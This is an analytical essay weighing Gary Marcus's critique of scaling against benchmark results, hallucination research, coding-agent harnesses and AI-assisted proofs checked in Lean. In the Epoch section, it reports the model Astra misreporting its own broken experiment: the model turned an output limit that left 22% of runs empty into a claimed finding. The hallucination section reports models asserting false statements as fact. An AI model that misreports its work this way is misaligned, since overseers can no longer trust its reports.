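Marcus's best evidence in 2022 that scale did not help everywhere was BIG-bench, where some scores had hardly risen with model size. Later that year Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, picked out 23 tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. They prompted existing models to write out their reasoning before answering. Google's PaLM passed the human average on 10 of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. On several tasks where scores had stayed flat as models grew, improvement required both scale and the new prompt, since scores rose with model size only when the models reasoned step by step.

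By early 2025 the leading models had nearly mastered the 23 tasks, so researchers at Google DeepMind wrote a harder replacement for each. On the new set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best model trained to reason averaged 44.8%. The gap suggests that the training method now mattered more than model size. Both scores also show how much harder the tasks could still be made.

Marcus then found what he called a knockout blow in a study from Apple. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Ordinary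 models matched or beat reasoning models on easy versions of the puzzles. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on hard versions. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help.

Critics raised three objections. Writing out tens of thousands of moves runs into the limit on a model's output, so a model might fail for lack of space. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Models that could not list every move could write a short program to do it. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus dismissed the replies as weak and noted that the most popular one was AI-generated,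 full of errors and written as a joke.

The joke does not settle the matter, since the puzzles said to be impossible really were. But the objections explain only part of the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, yet failed a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Lack of space cannot explain that difference. The most likely reason is that the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise with many published solutions. Marcus had made a similar point in 2018, when he distinguished cases near the training examples from cases far from them.

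Marcus also cites a 2026 Tufts University study by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, which compared robot-control models built on language models with a hybrid that had a symbolic planner. On a version of the Tower of Hanoi with three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best of the other models 34%. With four blocks, which neither kind had seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus concedes that its makers built it for this purpose, and results from robot controllers are weak evidence about the largest language models.

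Those models now do well on much harder problems than these. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which a world expert could typically do in about a day or less. Each model worked alone inside a harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's tools and controls its loop of actions. With web search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Without it, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each got 46. The physicists at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

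One problem that bears directly on Marcus's diagnosis requires adapting a published calculation for a five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 found the paper and used its formulas unchanged, much as Marcus's small networks of 1997 carried a final 0 over to odd numbers. Astra made the necessary changes. If this kind of error came from something all neural networks lack, the stronger models should have made it too. A defender of Marcus could answer that the models wrote and ran ordinary programs, even when they had no web access, so the test does not measure the neural network alone.

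There are other reasons for caution. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, and most of their problems extend a known technique to a new case. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the theoretical conditions behind published results and asked five models to work out the consequences. Without tools, the models solved between 19% and 74% of these problems. Tools helped four of the five models, but conceptual errors remained.

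Performance is much less even on work with no single right answer. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results by the standard it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that none met the standard.

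Misreading one's own broken experiment is a serious reasoning error for a researcher, but it is a much less basic one than losing count of frogs on a log. Reasoning errors as basic as the examples Marcus gave in 2022 have become much rarer, and those that matter now occur in tasks that nobody would have given GPT-3. Hong and colleagues have already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

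### Hallucination

Hallucination has been more persistent. In December 2025, Marcus still described it as a fault that instructions could not remove, and Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports his view that such problems are inherent in the technology.

OpenAI had offered a different explanation that September. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues traced the problem to two stages of a model's development. The first is pre-training. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Kalai's team argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

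The second is the way the field scores its models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, which is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for a guess becomes

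p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points and guessing stops paying.

OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave no more right answers than o4-mini, but it was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for o4-mini. It must have had some usable signal of which questions it was likely to get wrong. The improvement came from training the model to hold back, since scale would have produced more right answers.

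Newer models do not always do better. On OpenAI's test of questions about public figures, the hallucination rate rose from 16% for o1 to 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, all within a few months. All these figures are from 2025. The 2026 tests give examples instead of rates, such as Astra misreading an experiment or, without web access, rejecting two solvable physics problems as impossible. These examples show that the best models still present false statements as fact, but not how often.

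On Kalai's account, hallucination is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because the statistics of ordinary training explain it and suggest a remedy. Marcus can fairly reply that this concedes his main point, that the errors come from how the models work, but he has not shown that the remedy must be symbolic. Still, a model that declines half the questions is a limited success, and hallucination was already familiar in GPT-2 and is still unsolved in late 2026, which is long enough to qualify as a bottleneck. Of Marcus's three candidates, it comes closest to a Kuhnian anomaly.

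### Whether practitioners have lost confidence

A crisis also requires researchers to believe there is one. The clearest evidence on this is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They had not necessarily lost confidence in deep learning, since a researcher can doubt that a method will reach AGI and still use it every day. The survey also predates most of the results described above.

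Marcus saw opinion shifting at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, in December 2025. He wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that more and more major figures had realised "the jig is up", and named Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, whose keynote expressed serious concerns about the current approach. Sutton is an unlikely ally because his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat systems with researchers' own knowledge built in. He wants machines that learn from experience, not a return to symbolic rules.

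Other prominent doubters have pursued different approaches. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. His new company had by then raised money at a valuation of $32 billion. LeCun left Meta around the same time to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. These separate efforts look a little like the competing fixes proposed during a Kuhnian crisis.

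Most investment has stayed where it was, however. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) repeats a report that one family of Anthropic's models cost $10 billion to develop. The post is about falling share prices and AI companies' lack of profits, which he takes as signs that a bubble is bursting. He may be right, but falling share prices are not a scientific anomaly, and a technology can work well and still lose investors money.

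Anthropic warned investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #193*). A company about to sell shares has reasons to sound confident, but it would be unlikely to disclose this risk if its researchers thought the method was exhausted.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a veteran critic of AI hype, makes a case for looking beyond current methods that doesn't depend on there being a crisis. In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026) grants that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success". He compares them to steam power, which transformed the world repeatedly for almost two hundred years and then turned out to be wrong for aeroplanes. Nobody can predict when a winning technology will reach its limit, and he thinks new ones take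 decades of work to become practical. On that view, funders should support the successors while the current methods are still succeeding.

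## Whether models that use tools are the new paradigm

In April 2026, after the source code of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code leaked, Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that "the paradigm has changed". He credited the agent's success to symbolic methods rather than scale. If he is right, the field has made the shift he asked for without admitting it.

### o3, Grok 4 and Claude Code

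Marcus had set out most of the case nine months earlier, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). He describes GPT-2 as a pure language model and dates the change to 2023, when OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter. This tool lets a model write a Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it. The interpreter follows explicit rules over symbols, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic. He quotes Chollet, who says the same and calls these "universally accepted definitions".

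In one of Marcus's examples, ChatGPT filled in a five-by-five crossword grid without using code and gave 4 down as REACT, although the letters in that column spelled RCRCT. When OpenAI's o3 wrote a program, it built valid grids faster than Marcus could.

He thought the scores of xAI's Grok 4 sealed the argument. They came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from more than 100 disciplines. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* gives these figures for Grok 4 and two competitors:

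| Model (2025) | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 |
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 |

Tools helped all three models, but Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* notes that the tools could include web search as well as code, and looking up a fact is not symbolic reasoning. The gains also differed a lot between models, and Grok 4 without tools did slightly better than o3 with them. Training probably explains part of these differences. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) says the company taught the model to use tools through reinforcement learning, in a run with more than ten times the computing power of earlier ones. The chart that best supports Marcus's case for symbolic tools therefore also shows what scaled-up training can do with them.

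Claude Code relies on tools much more heavily. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix a failing test. The work then goes round a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools, such as reading a file or running a command.
2. The model generates text, which can include a tool request in a fixed format, for example to run the test.
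3. The harness parses the request, checks that the user's settings allow it, and runs the command.
4. The harness adds the output, perhaps an error message, to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.
5. The model proposes another action, such as an edit to the file. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

The harness is symbolic in the sense that it is an ordinary program. Marcus points to print.ts, a 3,167-line kernel in the leaked code with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He describes it as largely a big IF-THEN conditional inside a deterministic loop, which he says McCarthy and Minsky would have recognised at once. He argues that Anthropic built it this way because a language model is too erratic to trust with patterns that have to be right.

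The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A branch point is a place where a program chooses between alternatives, and any large piece of software has many of them. Marcus himself calls the code a mess. The kinds of decisions the branches make matter more than how many branches there are. In the loop above, ordinary code decides whether a command may run and what to do with its output, while the model works out what is wrong with the program and what to try next, whereas in the expert systems of the 1980s the rules contained the expertise.

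The timing also fits his explanation poorly. In July 2025 Marcus wrote that code agents "inevitably fall apart" when a more complex task requires reasoning. Claude Code was already on sale then and ran this kind of loop. In a follow-up to the April post, Marcus called Claude Code genuinely impressive, "in particular version 4.6", which is the version number of the model, not the harness.

### The dispute over the definition

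The opposing view is that a trained network calling ordinary software still belongs to the scaling programme. Python and web search are much older than these agents, and developers improve the agents largely by training better networks. On this view, Marcus has stretched "neurosymbolic" to cover any language model with a calculator, and has claimed credit for a success he did not expect. As late as July 2024, he predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* that generative AI would "soon flame out".

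Sutton's objection to building human knowledge into machines holds up fairly well despite the success of these agents. Scientific American quotes him telling the journal Nature that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". A Python interpreter contains no knowledge of crosswords, so the model has to supply it.

In October 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen went further and remarked that giving networks external symbol systems as tools fulfils early connectionist ideas. Connectionism explains thinking in terms of networks of simple units. In a chapter of its founding text, *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton asked how a brain good at matching patterns can do formal reasoning. They answered that people use external aids. Someone doing long multiplication on paper only has to recognise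 a small pattern, write down a digit and look at the page again. They suggested that with practice people learn to imagine the paper. A model that writes out its reasoning and uses Python for the arithmetic fits this description closely.

Marcus replies that he has always asked for hybrids. His 2018 paper proposed combining deep learning, which is strong in perception, with symbolic systems, which are strong in abstract reasoning. In a May post on X, Marcus (2026) called the spread of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools "absolute vindication" and predicted that people would soon forget they had ever argued against them. Hinton had argued against hybrids in 2018, despite the 1986 chapter. He told an audience that they were like adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, and that recent progress had not come "from people putting programs inside".

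Marcus described a hybrid system in 2018, so the charge that he discovered hybrids only recently is wrong. But in that system the network handled perception and the symbolic component handled inference, whereas in a coding agent the network also does much of the inference.

Marcus also sets a stricter standard in the 2025 post than his verdict on Claude Code suggests. He says there that adding a code interpreter to an LLM has value, but that AGI will need far more integration. Claude Code has an LLM at its core, and he writes in the same post that leaving LLMs at the core "may be a mistake".

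Marcus's 2022 working definition, in which an LLM is one component alongside a discrete symbolic memory, is easier to satisfy. Coding agents make the LLM one component of a larger system, and they can keep notes in files and read them later. But the notes are mostly ordinary prose, and no separate program draws inferences from them, so a strict reader could still say that these agents don't meet the definition.

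A taxonomy by the computer scientist Henry Kautz, from a 2020 lecture that he published in 2022 as *The Third AI Summer*, gives a more independent test. He sorted neurosymbolic systems by how the two parts fit together:

| Kautz's type | How the parts fit together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic Neuro symbolic | Symbols go in and come out, with a network in between | GPT-3, which turns words into words |
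| Symbolic[Neuro] | A symbolic program is in charge and calls a network | AlphaGo |
| Neuro \| Symbolic | A network turns raw input into symbols for a separate reasoner | Listing the objects in a picture, then reasoning over the list |
| Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro | Symbolic rules produce the network's training material | Learning calculus from problems that a program solved |
| Neuro_{Symbolic} | Logical rules shape the network itself | Logic Tensor Networks |
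| Neuro[Symbolic] | A network is in charge and calls a symbolic reasoner | An LLM that calls a calculator, on a generous reading |

Claude Code fits two categories in Kautz's taxonomy. It can be classed as Symbolic[Neuro], because its harness is a conventional program that calls a network on every turn, or as Neuro[Symbolic], because the network decides which tools to call. Marcus takes the first view in his April post, and Lampinen's remark reflects the second. However, by Neuro[Symbolic] Kautz meant a reasoner embedded inside the neural engine, and an external Python interpreter fits that description only loosely.

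Kautz's taxonomy cannot show that a paradigm shift has occurred. Its first type of neurosymbolic AI includes GPT-3, which Marcus put firmly in the old paradigm, so by Kautz's standard the field has always been neurosymbolic.

Specialists in neurosymbolic AI also disagree. Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote that people debate whether a Python interpreter counts "in just the same way" as a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, but they leave the question open. D'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, presents the field as an alternative to adding ever more computing power, prompting models to write out their reasoning, and aligning them by reinforcement learning. He argues that it should compress models and reuse symbolic knowledge instead. The companies behind today's agents rely on the methods he wants to replace, so his version of neurosymbolic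 AI has not prevailed.

In Kuhn's terms, too, the adoption of tools looks more like normal science absorbing a useful instrument than like a revolution, even if Marcus recommended that instrument and others mocked it. Developers of agents still train large transformers and compare them on benchmarks, and nobody had to give up the old approach to take up the new one.

### Mathematics with and without a proof checker

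The symbolic part's contribution is easier to see in mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can verify them. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules. A system can use Lean during training to grade practice attempts, while it searches for a proof, or only after the search to check the result.

In 2024 Google DeepMind used two hybrid systems on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model, which suggested extra points and lines to draw, with a symbolic engine that worked out what followed from them. In AlphaProof, a language model proposed steps in a search through formal proofs, and the proof assistant Lean verified them. Together the systems solved four problems, scoring 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Here the symbolic part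 helped to find the answers. Marcus admired the result but objected that people had first translated the problems into formal language, which he called a kind of cheat.

A year later, AI systems no longer needed that translation. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six 2025 problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the official questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit for human contestants, and OpenAI said its model had used no tools. This is the clearest evidence against Marcus's account. In 2024 he had written that LLMs "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and had credited the silver medal to the symbolic half. He could answer that such systems explore and compare many lines of solution, a technique he traces to symbolic AI, but a neural network writes the steps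 they compare, and it writes them in prose.

Olympiad problems have known answers and short proofs. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* reports the objection that these problems are more like homework than research. The results of 2026 answer this objection.

In September OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes the proof as a dense, AI-drafted manuscript of 166 pages that mathematicians believe is correct but have learned little from. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, highlights the formal Lean proof that OpenAI released with the manuscript. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, puts the Lean work at 17 hours, whereas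 people used to need about 40 hours to formalize one textbook page. At that rate, 166 pages would have taken people more than 6,600 hours.

The proof has a readable version and a separately timed formal version, which suggests that Lean was used mainly to check it, though the agents may also have tried individual steps in Lean. The speed of the translation matters because Marcus predicted, in a 2022 challenge to Elon Musk, that in 2029 AI would still be unable to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can verify. Translating one long proof doesn't show that AI can translate arbitrary ones, but the prediction now looks much less likely to hold.

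In November, Claude and the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that controls how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Alpöge's note describes a search through analogies. A known proof of a simpler version relies on functions that vanish many times over at the same point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive suggestion, which was to imitate this vanishing with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. The chain's length grows with the square root of the range of numbers under study. By his account, he and Claude came up with the ideas and "also formalized" the arguments in Lean as a further step.

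But Lean did more than confirm what people already knew. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper, that a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages, and that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. Only a mechanical check could establish that an argument of that size was right. Lean must also have rejected many lines that the model then repaired, so finding the details of the proof was probably hard to separate from checking them.

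Other checks of the proof soon followed. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran one with the help of Claude Code and found no errors in the 175,187 files. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts, which solve or make progress on 372 problems, is the least clear case. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had produced the proofs in one go before Lean verified them, or had gone back and forth with Lean. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither this nor the failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where a computer can check the answers.

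Later reports supply some of the information Marcus wanted. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz says that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it made progress on roughly 9% of them. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable code. The others had no published Lean proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, which a formal check would normally catch. So the model does not seem to have needed Lean for every result.

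Lean's role in training is still unknown. If it checked large numbers of practice proofs, a symbolic system helped form the network's abilities even where it took no part in the search. That would be a real contribution, of Kautz's fourth type, but it would also support Marcus's doubt about whether the method works in fields that have no such checker.

### Separating the model from its harness

Marcus says Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Two comparisons would test this. The first is to run the same model with and without its harness, or with a plain harness and an elaborate one. The second is to keep the harness fixed and swap in weaker and stronger models. If the symbolic software accounts for most of the improvement, changing the harness should affect performance much more than changing the model.

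In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix real reported bugs. It fixed 11% with a plain command line and 18% with an interface they had designed for language models. So a better interface can raise a model's score by more than half.

In 2025 the same group released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of Python and uses only the command line. On a set of 500 bug reports, GPT-4o solved about 22% with it and Claude Opus 4.5 about 74%. The later model may have been trained on some of the fixes, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, a strong model did very well with a harness that has almost none of the branching that impressed Marcus, and the same harness helped a weak model little.

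Both models in these tests needed the command line to look at files and run code, so the tests do not show that either could do the work without tools. For long exact procedures, tools can matter more than the choice of model. Marcus cites researchers who answered Apple's Tower of Hanoi study by letting models such as o3 write code, with much better results. The evidence supports his claim that tools are essential for this kind of work, but not his claim that tools, rather than scaling, explain the recent improvement. In programming, at least, the tools stayed the same while the models improved.

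In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far symbols get without a neural network. They ran their program, AlexNot, on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot searches for the short program that best accounts for the examples by breeding and varying candidate programs, guided by hand-written detectors for patterns such as movement and counting.

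AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Grok 4 set a record for commercial models in July 2025 by scoring 15.9% on a different set of tasks from the same benchmark. But Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026. AlexNot shows that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar puzzles very cheaply, but it doesn't show that the method can compete with the best neural networks.

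Case and Danger do not want a return to purely symbolic AI either. They combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest with about 24%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The two scores may not come from the same tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Unlike a coding agent, this hybrid has a symbolic half that can solve some problems without the network.
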